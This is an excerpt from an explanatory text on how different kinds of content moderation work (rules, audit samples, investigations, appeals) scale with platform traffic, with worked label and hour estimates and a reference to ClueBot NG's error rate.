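Different kinds of moderation work grow at different rates. A tenfold increase in posts does not make the rules ten times as long. Audits also grow slowly, because a random sample of 300 posts is about as informative on a site with ten million posts as on one with a million. But each combination of language and type of abuse needs its own sample. At 300 labels per combination, testing five types of abuse in 40 languages would take 60,000 labels, or about 167 hours at ten seconds a label.

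Investigation work grows more with the number of separate attackers than with the number of posts. One attacker who posts 10,000 identical messages may need less attention than ten attackers who each run a different campaign.

Appeals grow in proportion to traffic if the error rate stays the same. At ten million actions a day, the example's 1,980 cases would become 19,800 and take 990 hours. To keep them at 1,980, the site would have to cut wrongful flags from 1% of legitimate actions to 0.1%. ClueBot NG operates at that 0.1% rate, and it leaves about 60% of vandalism for people to find.
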